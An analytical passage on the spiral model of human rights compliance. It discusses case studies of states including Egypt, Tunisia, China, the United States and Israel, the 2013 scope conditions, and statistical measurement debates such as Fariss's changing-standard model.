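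The uprising of 2011 removed President Hosni Mubarak. Vis (2017) applied the spiral model to Egypt, Tunisia and Libya in a master's thesis, *Beyond the Arab Spring*, and found some improvement in all three countries, but also that a second uprising had held Egypt back. The thesis may overstate Egypt's progress, since in 2017 the Committee against Torture published a second inquiry that again found systematic torture. In September 2025 President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi pardoned Alaa Abdel Fattah, a British-Egyptian activist whose family had campaigned for his release for years. The pardon was a typical tactical concession, since many less famous prisoners remained in prison.

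Indonesia made concessions after a massacre in East Timor, which it had occupied since 1975. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on a procession of mourners at the Santa Cruz cemetery in Dili, the capital, and a foreign journalist filmed it. President Suharto responded with an official inquiry and, in 1993, a national human rights commission, which proved more independent than many critics had expected. The commission gave victims an official place to complain and continued after Suharto fell in 1998.

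Jetschke covered Indonesia in the 1999 book, under the title *Linking the unlinkable?*, and returned to it in *Human Rights and State Security* (2011). Nationalism matters in both works. When East Timor voted for independence in 1999, army-backed militias destroyed much of the territory. Indonesia tried eighteen people for the violence, and by 2008 its courts had acquitted all of them. Many Indonesians feared that other provinces would leave too, which helped the army present itself as the guardian of national unity and made its officers hard to punish.

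In March 2025 Indonesia's parliament widened the range of civilian posts open to serving military officers. That November President Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom the army had discharged in 1998 over the abduction of activists, declared Suharto a national hero.

### Governments that cannot do what they promise

Governments that say they cannot stop abuses are sometimes telling the truth. Risse and Börzel admit that the 1999 model assumed a government could stop abuses if it wanted to. They use the term limited statehood for places or policy areas in which a government cannot enforce its own decisions or does not control the use of force. It may have lost control of a province, be unable to enforce one kind of law, or have no control over one part of the population.

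Limited statehood is much more common than outright state failure. Risse and Börzel put Brazil and Mexico at the mild end of the range and Somalia and Sudan at the severe end. They also include southern Italy, where the authorities cannot enforce the law against people involved with the mafia. The table shows how they expect limited statehood to combine with regime type.

| Regime | Government can enforce its decisions | Government cannot enforce them everywhere |
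|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Violates rights because it is unwilling to protect them (the original model's case) | Violates rights because it is both unwilling and unable, as in Russia |
| Democratic | Mostly complies | Fails to protect rights because it is unable to, as in India |

Naming and shaming addresses the wrong problem for governments in the bottom right corner. Risse and Börzel argue that sanctions and persuasion will not work there unless someone also helps build courts, police forces and other institutions. Campaigners can also directly pressure the rebel groups or companies that commit the abuses.

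Even a strong government may control some of its employees better than others. Risse and Börzel expect it to have less trouble ending torture in the army, which has a clear chain of command, than in local police forces, citing Liese's research on Turkey. Turkey is a slightly awkward example, because its police belong to a national force under the interior ministry. Whether anybody checked on interrogations may have mattered more there than who gave the orders.

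Colombia seems to fit the concept of limited statehood well. In *Communicative Action and Human Rights in Colombia* (2009), Alison Brysk examined it as a country where extensive talk about human rights had failed to stop the violence. Its 1991 constitution gave human rights treaties a special place in domestic law, and in 1996 the government agreed to a UN human rights office in Bogotá. Citizens used the new constitution to sue the state, foreign monitors published their findings, and the United States Congress attached human rights conditions to military aid. But guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries dominated whole regions, and the paramilitaries did much of the killing. A president could truthfully say he had not ordered the killings, although many army officers were helping the paramilitaries.

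Colombia's special tribunal for the armed conflict, set up under the 2016 peace agreement, has counted at least 6,402 people whom soldiers killed between 2002 and 2008 and falsely presented as guerrillas killed in combat. Commanders wanted high body counts and rewarded units that produced them. Limited statehood cannot explain these killings, because the soldiers were under the state's command. A counter-frame comes closer to explaining them, because a public that wanted the guerrillas defeated took the body counts as good news. In September 2025, roughly twenty years after the killings, the tribunal sentenced twelve former soldiers for their part in 135 of these deaths.

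Colombia also shows how hard it is to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply. Risse and Börzel plotted 129 developing and transition countries by how democratic they were and how much control the state had, treating democracy as a sign of willingness. Most countries that violated civil rights were fairly authoritarian and had weak states. But elected governments can tolerate abuses or even want them, as Colombia's army shows, so democracy is only a rough sign of what a government intends.

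Some weak states, including Georgia, Haiti, Mali and Papua New Guinea, did not systematically violate civil rights, so a government does not need full control of its territory to avoid abusing people. How it treats the forces it does control may be a better sign of its intentions. A government that prosecutes abusive officers in the capital is more believable when it says it cannot reach those in a distant province. If it promotes abusive officers in the capital instead, foreign money for its police could make the abuse worse.

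### Tunisia and Morocco

Sieglinde Gränzer's chapter in the 1999 book, *Changing discourse*, compared Tunisia and Morocco, and Vera van Hüllen returned to the comparison in the 2013 volume, after the Arab uprisings. At first Tunisia looked like the better prospect. When Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in 1987, he released political prisoners, and the next year his government ratified the torture convention. He earned a good reputation abroad and kept some of it while his police crushed the Islamist opposition in the early 1990s. He also made sure that few Tunisians could use his early concessions. A 1992 law required the Tunisian Human Rights League to admit anyone who applied, which would have let the ruling party's supporters take it over. The league refused and had to shut down for a time.

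King Hassan II's government in Morocco had held prisoners for up to eighteen years in Tazmamart, a secret desert prison whose existence it denied. As criticism grew in France and elsewhere, the king set up an advisory council on human rights in 1990, emptied Tazmamart in 1991 and ratified the torture convention in 1993. Former prisoners and their families began to organise. In 2004 Hassan's son, Mohammed VI, appointed a truth commission that held public hearings and awarded compensation, but its rules barred it from naming the torturers. Risse and Börzel identify Morocco as the only authoritarian country among the original cases that improved without a change of regime.

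Protests reached both countries in the winter of 2010–11. Tunisian police shot demonstrators dead, but on 10 January the army stopped acting against the protesters. Vis recounts that Ben Ali fled four days later, after twenty-eight days of protest and twenty-three years in power. In Morocco, the king promised a new constitution within weeks of the first large protests, and voters approved it in July. By the time van Hüllen wrote, Tunisia's regime had collapsed after shutting out pressure, while Morocco's more responsive monarchy had survived.

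This is a problem for the idea that concessions trap rulers. Morocco's kings gave up the secret prison, accepted some scrutiny and kept most of their power. Their concessions may have eased pressure on them by giving critics some of what they wanted without letting them choose who ruled. The prisoners were still much better off. But the comparison cannot show that responsiveness saved the monarchy, because all eight Arab monarchies survived the uprisings of 2011, including some that conceded very little. Being a monarchy may have mattered more to the regime's survival than having a human rights council.

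Tunisia then had the political transformation that lasting improvement usually seems to require. It held free elections in October 2011 and adopted a liberal constitution in 2014, and in 2017 Vis rated its progress above that of Egypt and Libya. The gains lasted about ten years. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and he later replaced the constitution and dismissed judges. In March 2025 Tunisia withdrew its citizens' right to take cases against it directly to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. A month later a court in Tunis sentenced about forty people, including opposition politicians, to up to sixty-six years in prison for conspiring against the state.

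Morocco still has its monarchy, but it has not reached rule-consistent behaviour either. When young people protested over schools and hospitals in autumn 2025, security forces shot three people dead and prosecutors charged more than 2,000.

### How common stalling is

Researchers chose the more than twenty countries in these studies, and a country that signs treaties but keeps torturing people makes a more interesting article than one that signs and quietly improves. The studies therefore can't establish that most governments stop at promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments accept a norm and half of them obey it. If researchers study 30 per cent of the stalled countries but only 10 per cent of the others, they will publish fifteen studies of failure and five of success. A reviewer would then find stalling in 75 per cent of the cases, although the true rate is 50 per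 cent.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Researchers who study how transnational networks operate need countries where those networks are active, so they may overlook governments that signed a treaty and then faced no pressure to comply. Those governments probably stall more often than the ones foreign activists watch closely.

Whether a country appears to have succeeded also depends on when the study ends. A study of Tunisia that ended in 2015 would probably have described a success, while one that ended in 2009 or 2025 would describe a failure. Countries that seem stuck may just be slow, as Colombia's courts were. The model sets no time limit for moving between phases, so it is hard to say when a government has stalled for good.

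Case studies are much better at showing that something can happen, and how, than at showing how often it happens. Egypt alone proves that a government can accept the ban on torture for decades without obeying it. Detailed histories can also reveal whether a counter-frame, a weak state or a lack of foreign interest hindered compliance, which a count of countries would miss. To find out how often governments stall, a researcher would have to list every government that accepted the norm, including those nobody found interesting, and follow them all for the same number of years.

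## China, the United States, Israel and the conditions added to the model in 2013

Most of the governments in the 1999 book were vulnerable to foreign critics. China and the United States were much less vulnerable, and a powerful ally shielded Israel from most pressure. All three had joined the torture convention, so none rejected the norm outright. Their histories fit the spiral model poorly because China's concessions seem to have ended the pressure on it, while the United States began to torture prisoners after it had accepted the ban. In 2013 Risse, Ropp and Sikkink responded by listing the conditions under which they expect governments to keep their promises.

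### China after Tiananmen

China ratified the torture convention in October 1988. Eight months later its army killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands, while clearing protesters from the centre of Beijing. In August 1989 a UN sub-commission of human rights experts voted by secret ballot, 15 to 9, to express concern. This was the first time a UN human rights body had censured a permanent member of the Security Council.

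The Chinese government first replied that the killings were an internal affair, which fits the model's denial phase. In 1991 it changed its approach and published a white paper, *Human Rights in China*. The paper endorsed human rights as an ideal and ranked the right to subsistence first among them, but still treated them as mainly a domestic matter. Chinese diplomats could now argue about human rights instead of refusing to discuss them.

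Much of the argument took place in the UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of fifty-three governments. Western governments proposed a resolution criticising China nearly every year, and China usually blocked it with a "no-action motion", which asked the Commission not to vote on the resolution. In 1995 the motion failed on a tie of 22 to 22, and the resolution then lost by 21 to 20. A year later China's motion passed by 27 to 20.

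China had meanwhile begun to offer Western governments private talks about human rights, and made clear that it expected them to stop supporting resolutions in return. France, Germany, Italy and Spain withdrew their support in 1997. The next month, France's president flew to Beijing for the signing of an order for thirty Airbus aircraft. Denmark sponsored that year's resolution instead, and China's foreign ministry warned that the resolution would fall on the Danes' heads like a rock. In early 1998 both the European Union and the United States decided not to sponsor one. The United States tried again in several later years without success.

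China made concessions during the same period. It signed the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in October 1997 and released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known dissident, three weeks later. In October 1998 it signed the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which it has still not ratified. These steps helped Western governments justify dropping the resolutions, although under the entrapment argument they should have given critics something to use against China.

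The private talks weakened the critics further. Officials met once or twice a year, exchanged lists of prisoners and published little, so activists in China could not quote assurances they had not heard about. Katrin Kinzelbach studied the European talks in *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (2015) and concluded that they had helped Chinese officials learn how to answer criticism.

Researchers disagree about whether China ever left the denial phase. The white paper and the signatures look like tactical concessions, and a 2004 constitutional amendment committing the state to respect human rights even looks like prescriptive status. But the government has never stopped calling foreign criticism interference. In *China, the United Nations, and Human Rights* (1999), Ann Kent found that China adapted to the procedures of UN bodies more readily than it changed its conduct. Caroline Fleay's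 *Human Rights, Transnational Actors and the Chinese Government* (2006) points out that a powerful target can change the behaviour of the governments pressing it, which the model neglects. Kinzelbach's chapter in the 2013 volume, *Resisting the Power of Human Rights*, describes how the government kept resisting after making concessions. Stubbins Bates's *Sophisticated Constructivism in Human Rights Compliance Theory* (2014) reports that Kinzelbach also found local authorities breaking human rights norms.

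The dispute may be impossible to settle because the government uses arguments from several phases at once. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee that there were no re-education centres in Xinjiang, the western region where the state had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Two months later the regional government described the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, and the Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, voted 19 to 17 against debating the report. China's shift from denying the camps to justifying them had left the prisoners no better off.

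### The United States after 2001

The United States ratified the torture convention in 1994, and Congress made torture by Americans abroad a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison. In its first report to the Committee against Torture, in 1999, the government wrote that it categorically denounced torture. A researcher applying the spiral model that year could reasonably have placed the country in one of the last two phases.

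Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials began looking for ways around the ban on torture. In January 2002 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, put his name to a draft memo that listed a much lower risk of prosecution under the War Crimes Act as one advantage of declaring that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war did not apply to captured fighters. That summer lawyers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted a request for the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute interrogators. On 1 August the department's lawyers advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA then waterboarded three prisoners, one of them 183 times, and used other harsh methods on at least thirty-six more.

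In "The United States and Torture", her chapter in the 2013 volume, Kathryn Sikkink asked what US torture means for the model. As Stubbins Bates summarises it, officials knew about the prohibition when they authorised violations, and they narrowed the definition of torture to try to avoid prosecution. Sikkink takes this as a sign that the norm still affected what they did. A sceptic could answer that it affected only how they justified torture, since prisoners were tortured anyway.

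The CIA's later behaviour gives Sikkink some support. Its director suspended the harsh methods in June 2004, after the agency's own inspector general had criticised the programme and shortly before the Justice Department withdrew the 2002 opinion. His successor suspended them again in late 2005, when Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The interrogators evidently cared about having legal cover, and a government indifferent to the norm would not have needed it.

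In January 2009 President Barack Obama ordered all agencies to use only the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual, a public document. But any later president could have cancelled his order. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to write the same limit into law, and Obama signed it that November as part of the defence budget. The law covers prisoners held by any part of the government in an armed conflict, gives the International Committee of the Red Cross access to them, and requires regular reviews of the manual.

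Despite the apparent recovery, nobody who designed the programme was punished. The Justice Department closed its last criminal inquiries in 2012 without bringing charges. The fear of prosecution therefore proved exaggerated, and officials may remember that in a future emergency. The law also covers interrogation by the United States but not the treatment of people it hands over to others. In March and April 2025 the government sent 252 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, where guards tortured and beat them, according to the Salvadoran rights group Cristosal.

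American officials abandoned the ban on torture within a year of the September 11 attacks, before any court or foreign government could react. If a country can stop complying so quickly, researchers cannot treat rule-consistent behaviour as permanent, even when it has lasted many years.

### Two missed reviews in Geneva

The United States later withdrew from the Universal Periodic Review, one of the main procedures in which governments answer for their conduct. Since 2008, UN members have used it to question each other about their human rights records, and each country is reviewed every four to five years. The United States went through it in 2010, 2015 and 2020. During his first term, President Donald Trump pulled the country out of the Human Rights Council, which runs the reviews, but C-Fam's *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System* notes that his government still took part in them.

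The United States stopped taking part in the Universal Periodic Review in Trump's second term. The government did not file the national report due on 4 August 2025, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *U.S. Failure to Participate in Scheduled Human Rights Review Betrays Nation's Values* (2025), and it did not attend its review in Geneva on 7 November. The Human Rights Council urged it to cooperate and aimed to hold the review a year later, according to CGLJ's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). The United States missed the review again on 10 November 2026. No other country had ever missed its review twice, and the UN put off discussing a response until early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls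 on other governments to ensure there are consequences.

In their explanations, American officials attack the reviewers and not the idea of human rights. In 2025 the American mission accused the UN of "pretending to care about human rights" while shielding real violators (Adnkronos, *USA, UN human rights review boycotted, 'continuous prejudice towards Israel'*, 2025). A year later a State Department spokesperson said the Council "makes a mockery of human rights", according to a CBS News report from November 2026.

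This only partly fits the model's denial phase. A government in that phase typically refuses to answer to an international body, but it usually also says that the norm does not bind it. The United States instead appeals to the norm and rejects the people applying it. This may be easier to defend at home, since the Council's members do include governments that torture. The boycott also did not repeal the 2015 law, so the country has become less willing to answer to an international body without necessarily retreating from the norm itself.

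The U.S. boycott has still deprived foreign critics of useful material, because a government under review has to describe its own conduct in writing and respond to recommendations, and activists can quote those answers later. Foulkes (2026), in *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running*, reports that rights groups fear the absence could undermine accountability elsewhere. A government that dreads its own review can now point out that the United States missed two and has so far faced few consequences.

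### Israel and the argument from necessity

Israel never went through the model's denial phase in the usual way, because it did not argue that torture was an internal matter. In 1987 a commission led by Moshe Landau, a retired president of the Supreme Court, found that interrogators of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had used force on suspects and lied to courts about it for sixteen years. The commission condemned the lying but advised that interrogators could use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" when necessary to prevent attacks, and the government accepted the advice.

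In October 1991 Israel ratified the torture convention and both general human rights covenants, along with the conventions on children and on discrimination against women. It continued to use the interrogation methods that the Landau commission had allowed. Interrogators shook suspects violently, deprived them of sleep, and tied them in painful positions with sacks over their heads while loud music played. Israel told the Committee against Torture that none of this amounted to torture and that the interrogations had prevented about ninety attacks. In 1997 the committee found that the methods breached the convention. Israel accepted the norms in the two covenants but denied that they applied in the West Bank and Gaza.

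Israeli human rights organisations and Palestinian detainees challenged these methods in the High Court, which for years avoided a general ruling. In 1996 it lifted an order protecting one suspect after the state said he had information about planned attacks. But on 6 September 1999 nine judges ruled unanimously that the Shin Bet had no authority to use the methods. Parliament could still grant it that authority, and an interrogator on trial could argue that he had acted out of necessity.

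*Israel's Supreme Court and International Human Rights Law* (2000), by Andreas Laursen, examines the judgment. The judges mentioned the international ban on torture, but their main reason was that no Israeli statute allowed the methods. This makes it hard to know how much the treaties contributed. They may have made the judges more willing to act, since Israel had just spent several years defending the methods before a UN committee, but the court could have written much the same judgment if Israel had ratified none of the treaties.

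The ruling ended the routine use of several methods, but the exception for necessity soon became important. That autumn the attorney general issued guidelines on when he would not prosecute interrogators, and a Palestinian uprising began a year later. Eran Shor's *Conflict, Terrorism, and the Socialization of Human Rights Norms* (2008) uses Israel to argue that the model must account for violent conflict, which can halt or reverse a country's progress. By the early 2020s, former detainees had filed more than a thousand complaints against Shin Bet interrogators, and prosecutors had not charged anyone. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel detained thousands more Palestinians, many without charge. In November 2025 the Committee against Torture expressed deep concern about reports of a de facto state policy of organised and widespread torture. Israel rejects this description.

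### Four mechanisms and five conditions

The 1999 book paid most attention to pressure and persuasion. In the introduction to the 2013 volume, Risse and Ropp distinguish four mechanisms by which outsiders or domestic groups can move a government from commitment to compliance:

- Coercion forces the government to act, for example through military intervention or the order of a court.
- Incentives change what it gains or loses, as when a lender offers money or a trading partner threatens tariffs.
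- Persuasion gives it reasons to think the norm is right, or shames it in front of people whose opinion it values.
- Capacity-building gives it the means to comply, such as trained judges and police laboratories.

They then add five scope conditions, which must hold for these mechanisms to be expected to work. Regime type, material vulnerability and social vulnerability mainly affect whether a government is willing to comply. Material vulnerability is how much economic or military pressure can hurt it, and social vulnerability is how much it can suffer from losing standing in a group it wants to belong to. State capacity and centralised implementation affect whether it is able to comply. Implementation is centralised if the people who make the promise also control the people who must carry it out.

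The table applies the conditions to the treatment of prisoners in the three countries. The ratings are rough judgements, and some would change with the year.

| Condition | Favours compliance if | China | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Democratic | Authoritarian | Democratic | Democratic for its citizens, with military rule over Palestinians in the West Bank |
| State capacity | High | High | High | High |
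| Centralised implementation | Centralised | Mixed, with much left to local police | Centralised for the CIA and the army | Centralised for the Shin Bet |
| Material vulnerability | High | Moderate in the 1990s, low now | Low | High towards the United States, lower towards others |
| Social vulnerability | High | Moderate in the 1990s, lower now | Moderate | Moderate |

China fits the revised model fairly well. Its government was authoritarian, its economy was growing quickly, and its critics needed its market. Incentives briefly seemed promising in May 1993, when President Bill Clinton made the renewal of China's normal trade terms depend on progress in human rights. China freed some prisoners but did little else, and a year later Clinton renewed the terms anyway. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that American companies would protect them from the next such threat.

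The United States and Israel are harder to explain, since their regime type and both measures of ability seem to favour compliance. But their victims were mostly foreigners or Palestinians living under occupation, who could not vote. Democracy protects people partly because politicians fear losing their support, and members of the American Congress were not going to lose their seats over a prisoner in a secret jail in Thailand. At least some of these prisoners could go to court, which may be why judges did more than voters to limit the abuse in both countries.

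Centralised control over a disciplined security service can also help a government that wants to torture, whereas Risse and Ropp expect such control to aid compliance. It let Obama end the CIA's programme with one order, but it had also let his predecessor's officials start the programme with a few memos.

Material vulnerability matters little unless someone makes use of it. Israel depends heavily on American weapons and diplomatic support, so its vulnerability would be rated "high". But American governments have seldom threatened to withhold either over the treatment of detainees. The rating therefore describes what the United States could do to Israel, which may be a poor guide to what Israeli leaders expect it to do.

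### When one kind of pressure weakens another

In *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights*, Goodman and Jinks (2013) write that the spiral model assumes its four mechanisms broadly complement one another, which they call "empirically suspect". One mechanism may crowd out another by making it less effective, so using all four may not be a campaigner's best approach.

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that six of ten centres began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Apparently, parents had felt bad about making the teachers wait, but the fine led them to see lateness as something they could buy.

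Something similar could happen to a government that frees prisoners in return for trade. It may come to see prisoners as something to sell, which would give it a reason to arrest more. China's release of famous dissidents around summits and trade decisions looks a little like this. But unlike parents who feel guilty about keeping a teacher late, the leaders who ordered the arrests may never have felt any shame. In that case, trade benefits could not have weakened it, and offering them might have been the only thing that worked.

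Goodman and Jinks also discuss acculturation, a kind of influence missing from the list of four, in which people adopt the beliefs and habits of those around them without being paid and without judging whether the habits are right. A government might set up a human rights commission because every other government in its region has one. In their book *Socializing States* (2013), which Stubbins Bates reviews, they concede that acculturation spreads bad practices as easily as good ones and often produces only superficial conformity. It can also clash with persuasion, because critics trying to persuade a government have to bring its disagreements with other countries into the open, while acculturation works better when everybody emphasises what they have in common.

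The talks with China suggest another possible clash, in which training undermines persuasion. European diplomats hoped that regular meetings would teach Chinese officials about human rights law. If Kinzelbach is right, the officials did learn, and used their knowledge to deflect later criticism.

The order of the mechanisms may also matter, and some combinations could help. For example, a prosecution might convince officers that torture is a real crime, making a later training course more effective. Goodman and Jinks call for research on such sequences. Until that research is done, it is hard to say whether a campaign failed because it applied too little pressure or because its mechanisms undermined each other.

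### Whether the new conditions can be tested

Goodman and Jinks also credit the model with "clear, testable predictions". The 1999 version did predict fairly clearly that a government under sustained pressure from home and abroad would tend to move towards compliance. China and the United States count against that prediction. The 2013 version can explain both cases, but Risse and his colleagues already knew the outcomes when they chose the conditions. If a theory is given a new condition after every failure, it will fit all the failures but may not predict anything.

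Extra conditions can weaken a theory's predictions. If each of the five conditions is either favourable or unfavourable, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible types of country. Risse and Ropp say which way each condition affects compliance, but not by how much. The model can therefore rank two types only if one is at least as favourable as the other on every condition. Of the 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 pairs of different types, 3⁵ − 2⁵ = 211, or 43 per cent, meet this requirement. For the other 57 per cent, the model is compatible with either country behaving better.

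| Number of conditions | Pairs of types the model can rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 6 | 33% |

The last row matters because the threat of war or terrorism is a good candidate for a sixth condition. None of the five conditions covers it, although a violent threat was the main justification for abuse in both the United States and Israel. Stubbins Bates suggests more research on secrecy, which undermines accountability for secret detention and drone killings. Secrecy could become a seventh condition. Each addition would make the model more realistic but leave it with fewer definite predictions.

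Forty-three per cent is still a lot of predictions, and some of them are risky. By the ratings above, Israel is at least as favourable as the United States on every condition except perhaps regime type. If we count both as democracies, the model implies that Israel should treat prisoners no worse than the United States does. That was arguably true in 2002, when the CIA was adopting sleep deprivation and painful positions three years after Israel's judges had ruled against similar methods. It was probably false by 2025. Supporters of the model could fairly reply that Israel is not a democracy for the people it detains, but if they changed the rating only after seeing the result, the comparison would no longer test the model.

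Vulnerability is especially open to this problem, since researchers can easily judge how vulnerable a government was by whether it gave in. They would do better to measure vulnerability beforehand, for example by the share of a country's exports that go to its critics or of its weapons that come from them. Social vulnerability is harder to measure in advance, though a pending application to join an organisation such as the European Union would be a reasonable sign.

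The conditions also don't explain timing well. The United States was a strong, centralised democracy with little to fear from foreign pressure when it ratified the torture convention in 1994, when it authorised torture in 2002, and when it later stopped. Because these conditions stayed the same, they cannot by themselves explain why policy changed twice. At most, they may explain why the country could ignore its foreign critics for so long and why its own courts and legislature eventually intervened.

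Evidence from new kinds of cases is more valuable because nobody designed the conditions to fit it. Hyeran Jo and Katherine Bryant's chapter in the 2013 volume applied the model to rebel groups. Stubbins Bates reports that they found groups with a more centralised hierarchy complied more easily with norms protecting civilians. This supports the view that the condition on centralised implementation, which was first based on police forces and armies, also applies to other kinds of groups.

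The reviews in Geneva offer another small test, since they took place after Risse and his colleagues had written the book. Al Jazeera's *United States skips UN review of its human rights record* (2025) names Israel as the only other country that had failed to appear for its review. Israel missed its date in January 2013 but attended that October, after Germany and other friendly governments had urged it to. Western countries then admitted it to their regional group at the UN in Geneva, which it had long wanted to join. The United States, which needs much less from other governments, missed its second date as well as its first. The two vulnerability conditions would predict both outcomes. But two countries are a very small sample, and Trump's hostility to the UN might explain the American absence just as well.

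## Statistical studies of treaty promises, criticism and behaviour

Since the late 1990s, political scientists have studied the effects of treaties by comparing nearly every country, including the many that case studies left out. For each year, they record whether a government had joined a treaty and how badly it treated people, then look for a relationship between the two. Torture is much harder to record than treaty membership because governments hide it, and much of the disagreement among these researchers is about measurement.

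### Turning country reports into scores

The most widely used measure is the Political Terror Scale, which scores each country from 1 to 5 every year. Coders read the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and score each source separately. At level 1, the rule of law is secure and torture is rare. At level 3, the government imprisons many people for their politics, and political murders may be common. At level 5, terror reaches the whole population. *Justice Lost!* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2007) counts a state as repressive if it scores 3 or higher, and reports significant repression in 81 of the 168 states that Amnesty covered in 2003.

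The main alternative is the CIRI index, named after the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards. Its coders read the same reports but score torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment separately, from 0 for frequent abuse to 2 for none. Adding the four scores gives a total between 0 and 8. The separate scores are useful because a government under pressure may replace one abuse with another. Some researchers don't use the annual reports and instead compile lists of genocides and other mass killings or, like the Human Rights Measurement Initiative, survey people who work on human rights in each country.

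All of these scales are coarse. A government that reduces its killings from 3,000 a year to 1,000 may stay at level 5, and one that frees twelve of forty jailed strikers will not change its score on any scale. The scales therefore miss most tactical concessions and can only detect the large improvements that the spiral model expects near the end of the process.

### Comparing promises with behaviour

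Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, plotted the share of human rights treaties that the average state had ratified alongside the share of states that were repressive. Ratification climbed steeply, while repression did not fall. Their 2007 article estimated how likely a repressive state was to belong to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Convention against Torture, or both. The probability was 0.2 in 1976, the year the covenant came into force (another passage in the article gives 0.02), and almost 1 by 2003. Repressive states were as likely to join as other states, and those that joined showed no systematic improvement even fifteen years later.

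In her chapter of the 2013 volume, the political scientist Xinyuan Dai objected that this way of measuring the compliance gap compares the number of members, which can grow very quickly, with average behaviour, which cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership of a treaty rises from 20 to 90 per cent of countries, while average respect for the right rises from 40 to 50 on a scale where 100 is full compliance. The average country has moved from 60 points short of the promised standard to 50, but compliance would appear to have worsened sharply on a graph, because the line for respect starts 20 points above the line for membership and ends 40 points below it.

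Looking only at members does not solve the problem, because the membership changes. This table divides the same invented world into three groups.

| Group | Countries | Respect before | Respect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early members | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Later joiners | 70 | 33 | 47 |
| Countries that never join | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| All countries | 100 | 40 | 50 |

Average respect among members falls from 70 to 52 because governments with bad records have joined the treaty, although no group has become worse. Its drafters presumably wanted such governments to join.

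Dai's objection is a good reason to ignore the graph. It weakens the finding about fifteen years of membership much less, because for that finding Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui looked at what the joiners themselves did. A shrinking shortfall also does not show that the treaty helped. In the invented world, later joiners gained 14 points and countries that never joined gained 2. The treaty might explain all of that 12-point difference or none of it.

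### Whether the monitors became stricter

These comparisons assume that a score of 3 meant the same thing in 1980 as in 2005. On both the Political Terror Scale and the CIRI index, the world's average hardly changed for decades. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments did improve, but the scores didn't show it because monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse.

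There is decent historical evidence that monitoring of human rights abuses became more thorough and standards became stricter over time. In its early years Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners, and it did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been making opponents disappear since the 1960s. The US State Department's reports on Guatemala grew much longer between 1981 and 2001. In 1999, in *Selmouni v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts that it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

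Fariss built a statistical model to separate changes in behaviour from changes in the standard. The model assumes that each country has a true level of respect in each year, θ, which nobody can observe directly. In simplified form, the probability that coders give it the worst score is

F(α − βθ), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here β is how closely the scale follows true respect, and α is the threshold for the worst score. A higher α means stricter monitors. Earlier models kept the thresholds fixed. Fariss lets the thresholds change from year to year for eight scales that coders derived from monitors' reports. He keeps them fixed for five lists of extreme events, such as genocides, because their compilers revise past entries as new information appears.

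A rising threshold can make a country more likely to get the worst score even when it treats its prisoners better. For example, if β is 1, a country whose respect is 1 when the threshold is −1 has a chance of F(−2), or 12 per cent, of getting the worst score. If, years later, its respect has risen to 2 and the threshold to 1, the chance is F(−1), or 27 per cent.

When Fariss let the thresholds change over time, he found that respect declined until the late 1970s and then improved. His estimates cover 9,267 country-years (one country in one year) between 1949 and 2010. This model fits the data better than the fixed-threshold model, by more than 1,300 on a measure that penalises extra complexity and on which a difference of 5 or 10 is already substantial. The thresholds rose on some scales but stayed roughly level for political imprisonment, which had been Amnesty's subject from the start.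 This makes it less likely that the method would show monitors becoming stricter whatever the data.

Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged this argument in 2018. They doubted that the standard had changed and that mass killings belong to the same underlying process as other abuses. The point about killings seems the more damaging. If massacres became rarer because there were fewer civil wars, while police beat suspects as often as before, researchers using the model would wrongly infer from the unchanged torture scores that monitors had become stricter. Fariss defended both assumptions in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019), which includes a long appendix rebutting his critics line by line. Given what Amnesty and the European Court did, it is hard to believe that monitors' standards stayed the same. How much they rose is far less certain, because the size of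 the correction depends on how well the frequency of massacres indicates the level of abuse in ordinary police stations.

Governments joined human rights treaties while, on Fariss's account, monitors were becoming stricter, so comparing a country's scores ten years before and ten years after it joined may show a decline that never happened. Comparing members with non-members in the same year avoids much of this problem because the same monitors judged both. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss reported that ratifying human rights treaties goes with higher respect for rights once the scores are corrected for this change, which reverses the earlier finding that members behaved worse.

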